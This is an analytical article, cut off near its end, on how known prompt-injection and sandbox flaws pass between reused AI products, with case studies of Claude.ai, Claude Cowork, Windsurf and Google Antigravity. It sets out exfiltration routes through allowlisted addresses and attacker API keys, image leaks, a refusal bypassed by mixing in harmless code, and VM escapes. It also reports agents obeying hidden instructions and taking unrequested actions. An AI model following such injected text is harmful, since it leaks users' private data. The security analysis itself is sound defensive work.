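# How known, unfixed flaws carry over when AI components are reused in products for new users

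## What it means to ship a known flaw, and why the users matter

Companies usually build AI products from reusable components. The central component is usually a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. An agent program lets the model take actions, such as opening files or sending messages. The agent's code runs in an execution environment, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. The code also uses libraries of ordinary software. A company that already has these components can cheaply build a second product from them. For example, it might build an agent for programmers, find that the agent is good with files and web pages generally, give it a friendlier interface, and offer it to office workers or families.

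The second product then has the component's faults as well as its strengths, and the company may know about some of them. A known, unfixed flaw is a weakness that a product's maker has found or been told about, and that is still in the product people use. The maker may have decent reasons for leaving it there. A repair may cost too much or break a feature that customers need, and sometimes nobody knows how to fix the flaw. But the maker made that decision with certain users in mind. When the component is reused in a product for different users, does anyone reconsider it?

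### Prompt injection in a kitchen renovation

Suppose a homeowner asks an AI agent to compare three builders' quotes for a new kitchen, saved in a folder that also contains bank statements. The sender of one quote has added a line in white text on a white page, telling the agent to upload every bank statement in the folder to a web address. The homeowner can't see the line, but the agent reads it along with the prices and may obey it. This is called prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in a document, web page or message as if its user had given them. The upload would be data exfiltration, which means sending a user's data to someone else without authorization.

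Two safeguards could stop it. The agent may work inside a sandbox, an environment where code can reach only what the maker or user has allowed. If the sandbox contains only the three quotes, the agent can't read the bank statements. The sandbox may also have an allowlist of internet addresses it can contact. If the sender's address isn't on the list, the upload fails.

But an allowlist can't prevent exfiltration if an approved domain lets attackers collect data. In January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison described such a case on his weblog, involving an email assistant called Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message made the assistant send an attacker material from dozens of other emails, some of it financial and medical. The product loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included Google's documents domain, which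 also hosts Google Forms. Google Forms can store data sent in a page request, so the attacker set up a form to receive the material.

Superhuman issued a fix, but a fix of that kind closes only one route for data to leak out and leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, both the user's and the attacker's. Training and careful marking of outside text make attacks harder, but David C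 thinks it very possible that nothing will ever stop them completely. The risk that remains after safeguards are applied is called residual risk. Because of it, any company that ships an agent able to read other people's documents is, at present, shipping a known unfixed flaw.

### Risk acceptance and its premises

*Managing Information Security Risk*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, lists five responses to a risk: accept, avoid, mitigate, share or transfer it. A software maker accepts a risk when it decides to ship or keep running a system with a known flaw, on stated or unstated assumptions. It may make this decision in a launch review, its internal check on whether a product can be released. It may also publish some of its reasoning in a system card, a developer's report on the tests, known weaknesses and safeguards of a model or product.

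The assumptions do the work of premises in an argument. If one of them becomes false, the conclusion loses its support, even though nobody has touched the flaw. Four premises matter most:

- who uses the product;
- what data it can reach;
- which compensating controls hold, a compensating control being a measure on which the maker relies in place of a fix, such as a warning, an approval prompt or a duty on the user to watch what the agent does;
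- how many people are exposed.

Suppose a company makes a coding agent for a few thousand programmers. The agent works in a folder of test code, shows each command and waits for the user to approve it. Accepting some prompt-injection risk looks reasonable under those conditions. The company then puts the same agent into an office assistant with a hundred times as many users, which makes it more worthwhile for an attacker to write a malicious file. The folder now holds contracts and tax returns, and many of the new users cannot read a command. The approval prompt is unchanged, but it is a much weaker control because it depended on users who could judge what it showed. An engineer who compares the two versions of the agent will find no difference and may correctly report that no new flaw has appeared.

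Reuse can also reduce the risk. If the company gives the office assistant no network access at all, the assistant cannot carry out a hidden instruction to upload files. Either way, somebody has to check the premises against the new product, which is difficult when nobody wrote them down. NIST warns that managers who lack an explicit statement of assumptions can end up with different views of a risk, and that the organization then struggles to see how a risk accepted for one business function affects the others. NIST was writing for organizations that run their own information systems. A company selling to the public has a further difficulty, because the people who bear the risk are outside the organization and took no part in accepting it.

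### Inherited flaws and recurring ones

Two products often appear to have the same weakness, sometimes because one got it from the other. A flaw in code or configuration, such as a careless allowlist entry or a faulty library, passes directly between products that use the same copy. An edit can remove it. Willison recounts how Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets businesses run AI agents on customer records, kept an expired domain on its list of trusted image sources. Security researchers registered the domain and received customers' data there. Salesforce corrected the list. If a second product had used a copy of that list, that copy would have needed correcting too.

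A weakness in a model is harder to remove. It comes with the model into every product built on it, including products that share no other code, and the product's engineers can only limit the damage. Its severity is also easy to misjudge. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Injections in their original wording succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lowest at 0.49%. When the testers allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the attack as they went, success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. A company that accepted the risk based on GPT-5.5's 0.49% rate would have underestimated its exposure to attackers who revise their attacks and try again.

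Similar flaws can also appear in several products without being inherited. Products from Superhuman, Salesforce and Microsoft (its Copilot Cowork assistant) all leaked data through images. The attacker gets the agent to display an image whose web address contains the stolen data, and the data leaves when the image loads on the user's screen. Willison's accounts give no sign of a shared component, so the three companies seem to have made a similar mistake separately. This is evidence that the industry learns slowly, and a maker who had read about the earlier cases has less excuse. But it doesn't show that a company failed to revisit its own decision about the flaw, because the company with the later product may never have made one. Showing that would require a shared component and a maker who knew of the flaw before reusing it.

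### A worked example with invented numbers

Companies seldom publish the figures that would show how much each premise matters, so the ones here are made up.

Suppose 10,000 developers use an agent with a known prompt-injection flaw. Each has a 1% chance of encountering a malicious file. Half of those who encounter one notice and stop the agent in time, and the other half are harmed. The company then offers the same agent to 1,000,000 general users. Their chance of encountering a malicious file is also 1%, but only 5% of those who do notice in time.

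| | Developers | General users |
|---|---|---|
| People using the agent | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Meet a malicious file (1%) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Notice in time | 50 (half) | 500 (5%) |
| Harmed | 50 | 9,500 |

The harm is 190 times as great, though the flaw is unchanged. There are 100 times as many users, and the share who fail to notice is 1.9 times as high (0.95 against 0.5), so the harm grows by 100 × 1.9 = 190. Each person's risk nearly doubles, from 0.5% to 0.95%.

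The attention factor is small in this split partly because half the developers already miss the attack, so a less attentive group can at most double the rate. Had the developers caught 90% of attacks, only 10 of them would have come to harm, and the attention factor would be 9.5 instead of 1.9. The more a maker relied on the skill of its original users, the more a change of users matters. The calculation also leaves out two things that could matter more than either factor. It counts the people harmed but not what they lose, so a stolen tax return counts the same as stolen test code. It also holds the 1% attack rate fixed, although a larger public may well attract more attackers.

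### Do people notice, and do they act?

Researchers have tried to measure what the example assumed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android phones then showed before each installation, which listed what the new app could access. They surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without revealing that the research was about security. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. The researchers could classify the attention of 24 people in the laboratory. Ten of them did not know the list existed, and three others said they had stopped reading it. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. However, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe an installation they had cancelled because of the permission warnings.

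An installation screen appears once, before anything has happened, and nobody in the study was under attack. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an agent at work. In it, 303 people did ordinary jobs, such as picking a candidate from a pile of CVs or answering email, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. The researchers asked them afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen a single notice at the start, 8.6% had perceived something. A reminder beside every answer raised that to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%.

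Participants with advanced IT or coding expertise did no better than the others. With the single notice, 6.8% of them noticed something, compared with 9.6% of general users, and they also did slightly worse with the other two warnings. The worked example assumed that developers notice more. If these rates replace its invented ones, about 93 developers and 9,040 general users are harmed, a 97-fold rise due entirely to the larger number of users. The assumption would already have been false in the first product, before any reuse. But the gaps between the groups are only three or four points in small samples, and could be chance. The "general users" were also well educated, so the comparison is weak evidence about the public at large. Even these low rates may overstate how well users protect themselves, because someone can sense something odd without stopping an attack.

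There is evidence that skill helps with a different task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people check the work of a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect the automatic checks had missed. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the defects were ordinary errors, not attacks. The two results can both be true, because programmers know what bad code looks like, while an agent that has followed a stranger's instructions may produce perfectly good code. Confidence was a poor guide, since people rated theirs at four or five out of five on 79% of the defects they missed.

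An approval prompt requires the user to do more than notice it, because the agent stops until the user answers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which violated the user's earlier instructions. In one case the user had said to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent, misled by an injected note, asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient was correct and the file name looked ordinary. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a display that restated the user's instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24%, though the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. The wording of a prompt evidently matters a good deal, but it is less clear that the gain would last, because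 these volunteers had nothing to do except review requests and made only twelve decisions each.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action still let through 40% of the excess ones. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", and when the agent asked about an excess action, they approved it 67% of the time. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since one of the excess actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone accepted. The agent was overeager rather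 than hijacked, so the figures measure how readily people agree to unrequested actions, not how well they spot an attacker.

In real use, people can also turn off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users had chosen to allow everything rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

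Even a careful user can judge only what appears on the screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition, run with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, in which an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no hint of it. In one scenario, the injection was an instruction for the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary the user received.

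## Claude's code execution and Claude Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Eleven weeks earlier, a security researcher had told Anthropic how an attacker could steal private data from Claude.ai, its chat product. Two days after Cowork's launch, a security firm used the same route to take files from Cowork. Anthropic has since published a detailed account of how it built Cowork's sandbox. Few reused flaws are as well documented by the company responsible, though some of the most important details are missing.

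### The October 2025 report

Claude.ai gained the ability to write and run code on 9 September 2025, and the feature had reached every paid plan by the end of the month, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A user could ask for a budget spreadsheet, and Claude would write a program that built one. The programs ran in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Programs often need extra libraries, so by default the sandbox could contact a short allowlist of addresses, mostly services programmers download code from. The list also included Anthropic's API, which other software uses to send requests to Claude.

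Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, realized that this entry gave data a way out. He explained how in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a post on the weblog he runs. The API includes a service for storing files, which any Anthropic customer can use. Each request carries a key that identifies a customer, and the file goes into that customer's account. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a document, and a user asks Claude to summarize it.
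2. Claude follows the hidden instructions and copies private material into a file inside the sandbox.
3. Claude uploads the file to Anthropic's API with a key that the attacker supplied.
4. The allowlist permits the request because it is going to Anthropic's address, and the file arrives in the attacker's account.

The allowlist worked as its makers intended. It checked the destination against a list, and the destination was genuine. But no part of the system checked whether the key belonged to the logged-in user. Google Forms was likewise a genuine, permitted destination in the Superhuman theft.

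In Rehberger's demonstration, the attack stole the user's most recent conversation, which Claude could look up because Anthropic had recently let it search past chats. An attacker could make several uploads of up to 30 megabytes each. The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude refused later versions until Rehberger mixed the request with harmless code.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for security reports. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying it was out of scope because it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed and published his findings. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that the report had been closed because of a process error. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* places this reversal after he published. SecurityWeek asked Anthropic whether it planned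 a mitigation, but the article includes no answer.

The dispute over the label had practical consequences. If the flaw is that a document can mislead the model, it is part of the residual risk of every such agent, but if the flaw is that the sandbox accepts any customer's key, an engineer can fix it. In his post, Rehberger proposed restricting the sandbox so that Claude can communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

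Until then, Anthropic relied partly on its users. On its help page *Create and edit files with Claude*, the company warns that an attacker could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties. It recommends that users "monitor Claude while using the feature" and stop it if it accesses data unexpectedly. It also lists other safeguards, including a time limit on tasks and a classifier that looks for injected instructions.

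The same page describes a much stronger measure, which is to turn network access off. Nothing can then leave the sandbox, although data can still leave through any outside services the user has connected to Claude. Anthropic made this the default for new Enterprise customers, but network access is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans, which individuals use. The page lists both defaults for Team plans. This left the riskier setting with the people least likely to have anyone to advise them. There may be good reasons for the difference, since a large company has more to lose and has administrators who can turn on network access when they need it.

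### The same route in Cowork

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan, at $100 or $200 a month. Users give it a folder on their computer and a task. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported suggested uses, including tidying a downloads folder and turning screenshots into a list of expenses. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, Anthropic said it had built the product in about a week and a half and that Claude Code, its agent for programmers, had written all of the code. Rehberger's report was about two months old when that work began, if the work continued until the launch.

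*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security firm PromptArmor on 14 January, demonstrates the attack. A user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, uploads a document of a kind that people share online, and asks for an analysis. The uploaded document contains hidden instructions. Cowork follows them and, without asking for approval, uploads a loan estimate, including financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to an account that the attacker controls. The main demonstration used Haiku, the smallest Claude model. In a separate test, Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, sent out customer records in the same way.

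PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier flaw but had not fixed it. Two days later, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed plans to update Cowork's sandbox, including how it handled the API.

The same day, 16 January, Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on its $20 Pro plan. The flaw was now public and Anthropic had said it would change the sandbox, but the earliest date given for that change is a month later. Whatever the Cowork team knew at launch, the company knew of the flaw when it widened the product's audience. It may have judged a few more weeks of exposure acceptable, given the warnings it had published, but it has not explained the decision.

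### What Cowork inherited

Press accounts differ on where the flaw began. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places it in Claude Code, as does Apostol. But Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red is about the code execution feature of Claude.ai, as PromptArmor and The Decoder correctly report.

The mistake is understandable, because Cowork does descend from Claude Code. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Security Boulevard, described Cowork as "built on the very same foundations". After trying it on launch day, Willison (2026) concluded in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that it was Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a preconfigured sandbox. Cowork therefore got its agent from Claude Code, but it also had a flaw that a researcher had found in a different product.

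| | Claude.ai code execution | Claude Code | Cowork at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | General public | Programmers | Office workers, mostly not programmers |
| Where code runs | Container on Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Private data within reach | The conversation, past chats, connected services | Files on the computer | Chosen folders, connected services |
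| What Anthropic asks of users | Watch Claude and stop it if necessary | Judge commands before approving them | Watch for suspicious actions |

The flaw started in Claude.ai rather than Claude Code, so the change in users was smaller than in the worked example, where a risk accepted for programmers was passed on to everyone else. Anthropic had promoted code execution in Claude.ai to people without "specialized software skills", and asking them to monitor a running program was already optimistic. The data at risk changed more. An attacker who reached Claude.ai could take what was in the conversation or in connected services. In Cowork, the attacker could take files from a folder on the user's own computer, and Anthropic was encouraging people to give it access to such folders.

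What passed from one sandbox to the other is harder to establish. Claude.ai runs code in a container, a walled-off area on a shared server, with a tool named gVisor enforcing the walls. Cowork used a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. These barriers are different software, and both worked. The fault was in the proxy, a program Anthropic wrote itself to relay network traffic and apply the allowlist. In its later account of the design, Anthropic first mentions "our custom proxy" when discussing Claude.ai, then returns to it when describing the Cowork incident. That could mean that both products use one proxy, or equally that Anthropic wrote one for each.

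Cowork had its own reason to allow access to Anthropic's API, though somebody could also have copied the allowlist from one product to the other. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, which therefore had to contact the API to get any response from the model. An engineer starting with an empty list would have had to add that address. According to Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, the ready-made container that Anthropic offers for running Claude Code also permits the API by default. Each of the three environments could have acquired this permission independently.

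The evidence therefore best supports a shared design assumption that Anthropic's own address was a safe place to send data. An assumption is harder to trace than a faulty library, and correcting one product's allowlist doesn't protect the next product, because the next team can independently make the same reasonable-looking choice. PromptArmor's description of a single vulnerability in "Claude's coding environment" that "extends to Cowork" goes somewhat further than the public evidence allows. Still, this was not a coincidence between unrelated companies, as the image leaks at Superhuman and Salesforce seem to have been, because Anthropic built both sandboxes and had had the report that disproved the assumption since October.

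Microsoft's Copilot Cowork illustrates why a resemblance between two products doesn't prove that they share a flaw. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* (2026), a post on a personal blog, asserts that Microsoft's product contains the same engine as Anthropic's, but without confirmation from Microsoft, the extent of the sharing is uncertain. The flaw that PromptArmor found in Copilot Cowork in May 2026 was an image leak like those at Superhuman and Salesforce, and it did not involve Anthropic's API. Willison explains that the images arrived in emails that the agent could send to the user's own inbox without approval, and that the leaked data could include links that let anyone download the user's OneDrive files.

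PromptArmor found another way out of the product a month later. *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how to bypass a sandbox that Microsoft intended to block network access. Microsoft received the report on 24 June 2026 and had mitigated the flaw by 19 August. Neither finding is evidence that the Files API flaw reached Microsoft's product, even if the two companies' agents share an engine.

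### Anthropic's account of the design

Anthropic explained its reasoning in a May 2026 engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*. The post describes how the company protects all three products and lists several risks the company missed. Willison, who often complains that companies document their sandboxes poorly, called the post "fantastic".

For Claude Code, Anthropic began with approval prompts. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because the typical user was a developer who could read the commands. In its usage data, people approved about 93% of the prompts. A careful person would also approve most prompts, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. But Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention as the prompts piled up, and that this problem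 appeared within weeks. It responded with a sandbox that let the agent work freely inside one folder without network access, which cut the number of prompts by 84%.

Even people with the right skills can fail at this job. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee instructions to run in Claude Code. They looked like ordinary work, but one step sent the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. The employee ran them. Claude sent the login details in 24 of 25 attempts with the same instructions. One case is too little to judge programmers in general, but the test shows why Anthropic came to trust limits on the network more than the judgment of either the person or the model.

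Anthropic decided that approval prompts might not work as well for Cowork's users, writing that an office worker "shouldn't be expected to judge" the commands an agent runs. It therefore ran Cowork in a virtual machine, where only the folder the user selected and a settings folder were visible. Passwords stayed outside. Claude Code has a component outside its sandbox that can grant exceptions, which a tired user or a persuasive injection might misuse. Cowork at first had no such component. From this comparison, Anthropic draws the general rule that the less able users are to oversee an agent, the stronger its isolation should be.

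Anthropic reconsidered its old decision in light of the new users. It asked whether they could operate the control that came with the agent, concluded that they could not, and built a different one. The change made an early version of Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The review seems to have covered only the approval prompts, however. Anthropic wrote of the stolen files that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." A virtual machine is good at keeping code away from the rest of the computer, but the files did not have to cross that boundary. They left through an address that the machine was allowed to contact.

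Anthropic lists the flaw under the heading "Risk we missed". It says it used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now thinks of it as granting access to every function available at each address. It credits the discovery to a third party's disclosure about Cowork, but does not mention Rehberger's report, which described the same route through the same service 79 days before Cowork launched.

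"Missed" may accurately describe what happened on the Cowork team. Its engineers may never have seen a report about Claude.ai, especially one that the company had at first filed under model safety. In that case, Anthropic lacked a reliable way to tell teams about flaws known in other products. Or someone on the team may have seen the report and thought it irrelevant or not urgent. Anthropic has not said which. A shared register of known flaws would help if the engineers never saw the report, but would do little if they saw it and misjudged it.

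### The repair and its reach

The repair gives each Cowork virtual machine a session token, a temporary credential for that session. A proxy inside the machine intercepts every request to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. The effect is close to what Rehberger had recommended in October, so the company could have acted without waiting for new research.

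The date of the repair is uncertain. Apostol described it as planned on 16 January, and by the end of May Anthropic described it as done. Anthropic's release notes, which record every expansion of Cowork, have no entry for it. The only specific date comes from Rentier Digital, which called the flaw "partially patched" in a March update and reported that Anthropic had changed the virtual machine in mid-February. That is weak evidence, but it fits the other dates. If it is right, the repair came about a month after PromptArmor's demonstration and almost four months after Rehberger's report.

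It is also unclear whether Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude.ai. The proxy it describes runs inside Cowork's virtual machine, which Claude.ai does not use. Anthropic could have made an equivalent change on its own servers without announcing it. Its help page still gives a general warning about leaks and advises users to monitor Claude, but a company could reasonably keep both after closing one route for leaks. Free users can now run code too, so if the flaw is still there, more people are exposed to it than in October 2025.

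Anthropic does fix leaks of this general type in Claude.ai. In July 2026 Willison wrote about Ayush Paul, who had found a way to make the chat product reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its tool for opening web pages. Anthropic blocked this method but paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem. By the company's own account, the flaw was known and unfixed when Paul reported it.

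Checking tokens also does not change any other address on an allowlist. Rehberger had warned that other approved addresses in Claude.ai might permit similar thefts. Anthropic's new way of thinking about allowlists raises the same concern, because someone would have to examine everything a stranger can do at each address.

### Asking users to watch

Cowork launched with a page of safety advice, which included keeping sensitive files such as financial documents away from the agent and monitoring Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that it was not fair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users".

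PromptArmor's demonstration supports him. The upload appeared on screen only as a running command, which a user had to expand to see the details. Those details showed a file going to Anthropic, the company whose product the user had open. To recognize a theft, the user would have had to know that the key in the request belonged to somebody else. A programmer could easily have missed it. Even the interrupting alerts that Li and colleagues tested left most people unaware that anything was wrong, and unlike advice on a help page, those alerts appeared at the right moment.

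Anthropic's engineers evidently agree with much of this. In their comparison of the three products, they mark reliance on the user as not applicable to Cowork. In practice, however, the user is still part of the defense. In a later version of the safety page, from after Cowork gained the ability to operate the user's screen, Anthropic still tells people to monitor Claude for suspicious actions. It adds that clicking and typing on the screen are not subject to the permission checks that govern Cowork's other tools, and asks users to be especially cautious. Anthropic's documentation also lists approval prompts among the controls on tools that run outside the virtual machine.

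The advice about sensitive files is better because anyone can follow it without understanding commands, but it conflicts with the reasons for using the product. Somebody who wants an expense list from a pile of receipts has to hand over financial documents. The page also told people to be careful if they extended Claude's default internet access, which suggests that the default was safe. Rehberger and PromptArmor had both already extracted data with the default settings.

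Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the risks, since users would have been worse off if it had said nothing. In its launch announcement, it named prompt injection and admitted that securing agents was still unsolved. It also had new users in mind, acknowledging that Cowork might be someone's first experience of a tool that does more than converse. Willison praised the company for being honest that no defense could guarantee safety.

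Anthropic could also point out that it launched Cowork as a "research preview". A preview goes to a limited group who have chosen to use an unfinished product, partly so that outsiders can find faults before general release. In a sense this worked, because PromptArmor found the fault in two days and, if the February date is correct, Anthropic fixed it well before making Cowork generally available on 9 April.

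The defense would be stronger if the preview had uncovered something new. Rehberger had already described the route and the remedy, so Anthropic exposed early subscribers to a flaw it could have fixed before launch. The group also didn't stay limited for long, since Pro subscribers got access four days later. A subscriber who read "research preview" might expect crashes or clumsy results, but would have no reason to suspect that files could be sent to a stranger through an approved address.

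Anthropic dropped the label, but the French cybersecurity agency did not agree that Cowork had left the experimental stage. On 13 April, four days after the general release, the agency's incident response center advised against using autonomous personal assistants on work computers in their current state. MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026), which names Cowork among the products affected, stresses that the agency meant this advice to apply until such a product was stable and proven.

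### Two sandbox reports from July 2026

Anthropic had come to rely on a virtual machine instead of the user's judgment, so its response to reports that the machine can fail matters. Two such reports became public in July 2026.

The security company Armadin showed that an attacker could take full control inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and remove its network restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Armadin reported this on 20 March, and Anthropic replied four days later that it did not qualify as a security issue. Anthropic argued that the attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's computer. This is a common position in computer security, because someone who can do that can usually read the victim's files without Cowork. The argument applies equally to programmers and office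 workers, so a change of users is no reason to revisit it.

Armadin did point out that developers used to be the ones installing virtual machines, and that putting them on everybody's computer creates areas that a company's security software cannot inspect. Anthropic had conceded this in May, when it listed the lack of visibility among the risks it had missed. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

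Accomplish AI's report is harder to dismiss on the same grounds. Its researchers gave a new Cowork session one folder and one short message. The agent then used a flaw in Linux, the operating system inside the virtual machine, to get out and read and change files elsewhere on the Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. Neither that article nor Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* gives a reason. Perhaps Anthropic thought someone else should fix the Linux flaw. But Cowork supplies its own copy of Linux, so users depend on Anthropic to update it.

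Sources conflict on whether anyone fixed the problem. 9to5Mac repeats an estimate that 500,000 Mac users were affected before a patch. Wynne, in *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork*, quotes the same news report, from The Hacker News, which mentions a patch and then says that Anthropic closed the matter without issuing a fix. These statements probably refer to different things. Techzine notes that the Linux developers patched their flaw in mid-June. Anthropic issued no specific patch for Cowork, but the next version ran tasks by default on Anthropic's servers, where the agent cannot reach the user's Mac by this route.

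That change protects most people but does not fix the local version. The Next Web reports that anyone who still runs Cowork on their own Mac remains exposed unless they harden the setup themselves. The researchers' instructions include disabling unprivileged user namespaces and running the Cowork daemon with strict mount protections, but Anthropic had chosen the virtual machine for people who could not be expected to understand a command that deletes temporary files.

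## Windsurf and Google Antigravity

Anthropic built both Claude.ai and Cowork, so the company that received the October report also launched the January product. Google, by contrast, built its coding tool Antigravity partly from code licensed from a startup called Windsurf. Johann Rehberger had reported flaws in Windsurf's product six weeks before that deal, and he found several of the same flaws in Antigravity when it came out in November 2025.

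### Two companies with the same code

Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in AI agent. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to buy the company for $3 billion, but its exclusivity period expired in July, according to Fortune's *The exclusivity on OpenAI's $3 billion acquisition for coding startup Windsurf* (2025). Google immediately hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its research staff. It also paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*, but took no stake in the company.

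Under a non-exclusive licence, the original owner can keep using and selling its technology, so two companies now had the code. If one fixed a flaw, it would remain in the other's copy unless someone shared the fix. It is not publicly known whether Windsurf gave Google a list of its open security reports.

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025. In *RCE in Google Antigravity*, a researcher who signs as sudi describes taking the program apart and finding Windsurf's name still in it, along with Codeium, the startup's former name. The program also contained an internal message that the "WindsurfBrowser API" had started successfully. These traces show that Windsurf and Antigravity share code, whereas for Claude.ai and Cowork the public evidence supports only a shared assumption about which addresses were safe.

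### Three flaws that probably came with the code

Rehberger tested Antigravity in its first week to see whether Google had dealt with the flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May. He wrote in Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that it had not. He demonstrated five flaws, three of which appear to be inherited directly from Windsurf.

One flaw concerns the tools that link an agent to outside services, such as Slack or a task tracker, through a standard called MCP. Antigravity let the agent use these tools without asking and gave users no way to require approval. Rehberger had described the same omission in Windsurf in Embrace the Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration*, where a comment planted in a code file made the agent copy a message from a private Slack channel into a public one. In both products, users could protect themselves only by turning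 off individual tools.

Another flaw is in the tool that fetches web pages. A hijacked agent can read the file where a developer keeps passwords and send its contents to an attacker's site in a page request. The security company Tenable (2025) had found that a tool with the same name ran without approval in Windsurf. Tenable reported this to Windsurf in July, and Windsurf replied in August that the bug was in its priority queue.

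The remaining flaw is the image leak, which also appeared in Superhuman and Salesforce. Rehberger took an example attack that had worked against Windsurf, planted it in a code file and asked Antigravity to explain the file. The agent read the developer's secrets and leaked them.

Inheritance is by far the most likely explanation for the flaws the two products have in common, because the products share code, a tool has the same name in both, and an attack on one was reused on the other. Similar flaws alone would be weaker evidence, since unrelated coding agents can have them too. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper that draws together the findings Rehberger published in August 2025, identifies weaknesses that recur across several vendors' products. Confirming inheritance for each flaw would require comparing the two companies' code.

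### A default that Google could have changed

By default, Antigravity's agent decided whether a command was safe to run or needed the developer's approval. Rehberger compared this to rolling dice. The models refused his first attempts to make them download and run a stranger's program. After some changes, he succeeded with both Gemini 3, Google's own model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Antigravity also offered, so switching from one to the other would not have fixed the problem.

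Windsurf also had a setting for automatic execution. The security company HiddenLayer reports in its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) that it turned the setting off and could still make the agent leak a secret by another route. The setting may well have come to Google with the code, but Google chose the default for its own product and could have changed it without rewriting anything else.

Developers dislike interruptions and, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, approve most approval prompts anyway, so Google had a reason to recommend a mode in which the agent decides when to consult the user. Google called this mode "a good balance". That position is defensible if the agent judges commands well, but it is much weaker when the command comes from an attacker who has had time to find wording that the model accepts.

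### Text that only the model can read

The fifth flaw is in Gemini, so it would have reached Antigravity even if Google had written every line of the editor itself.

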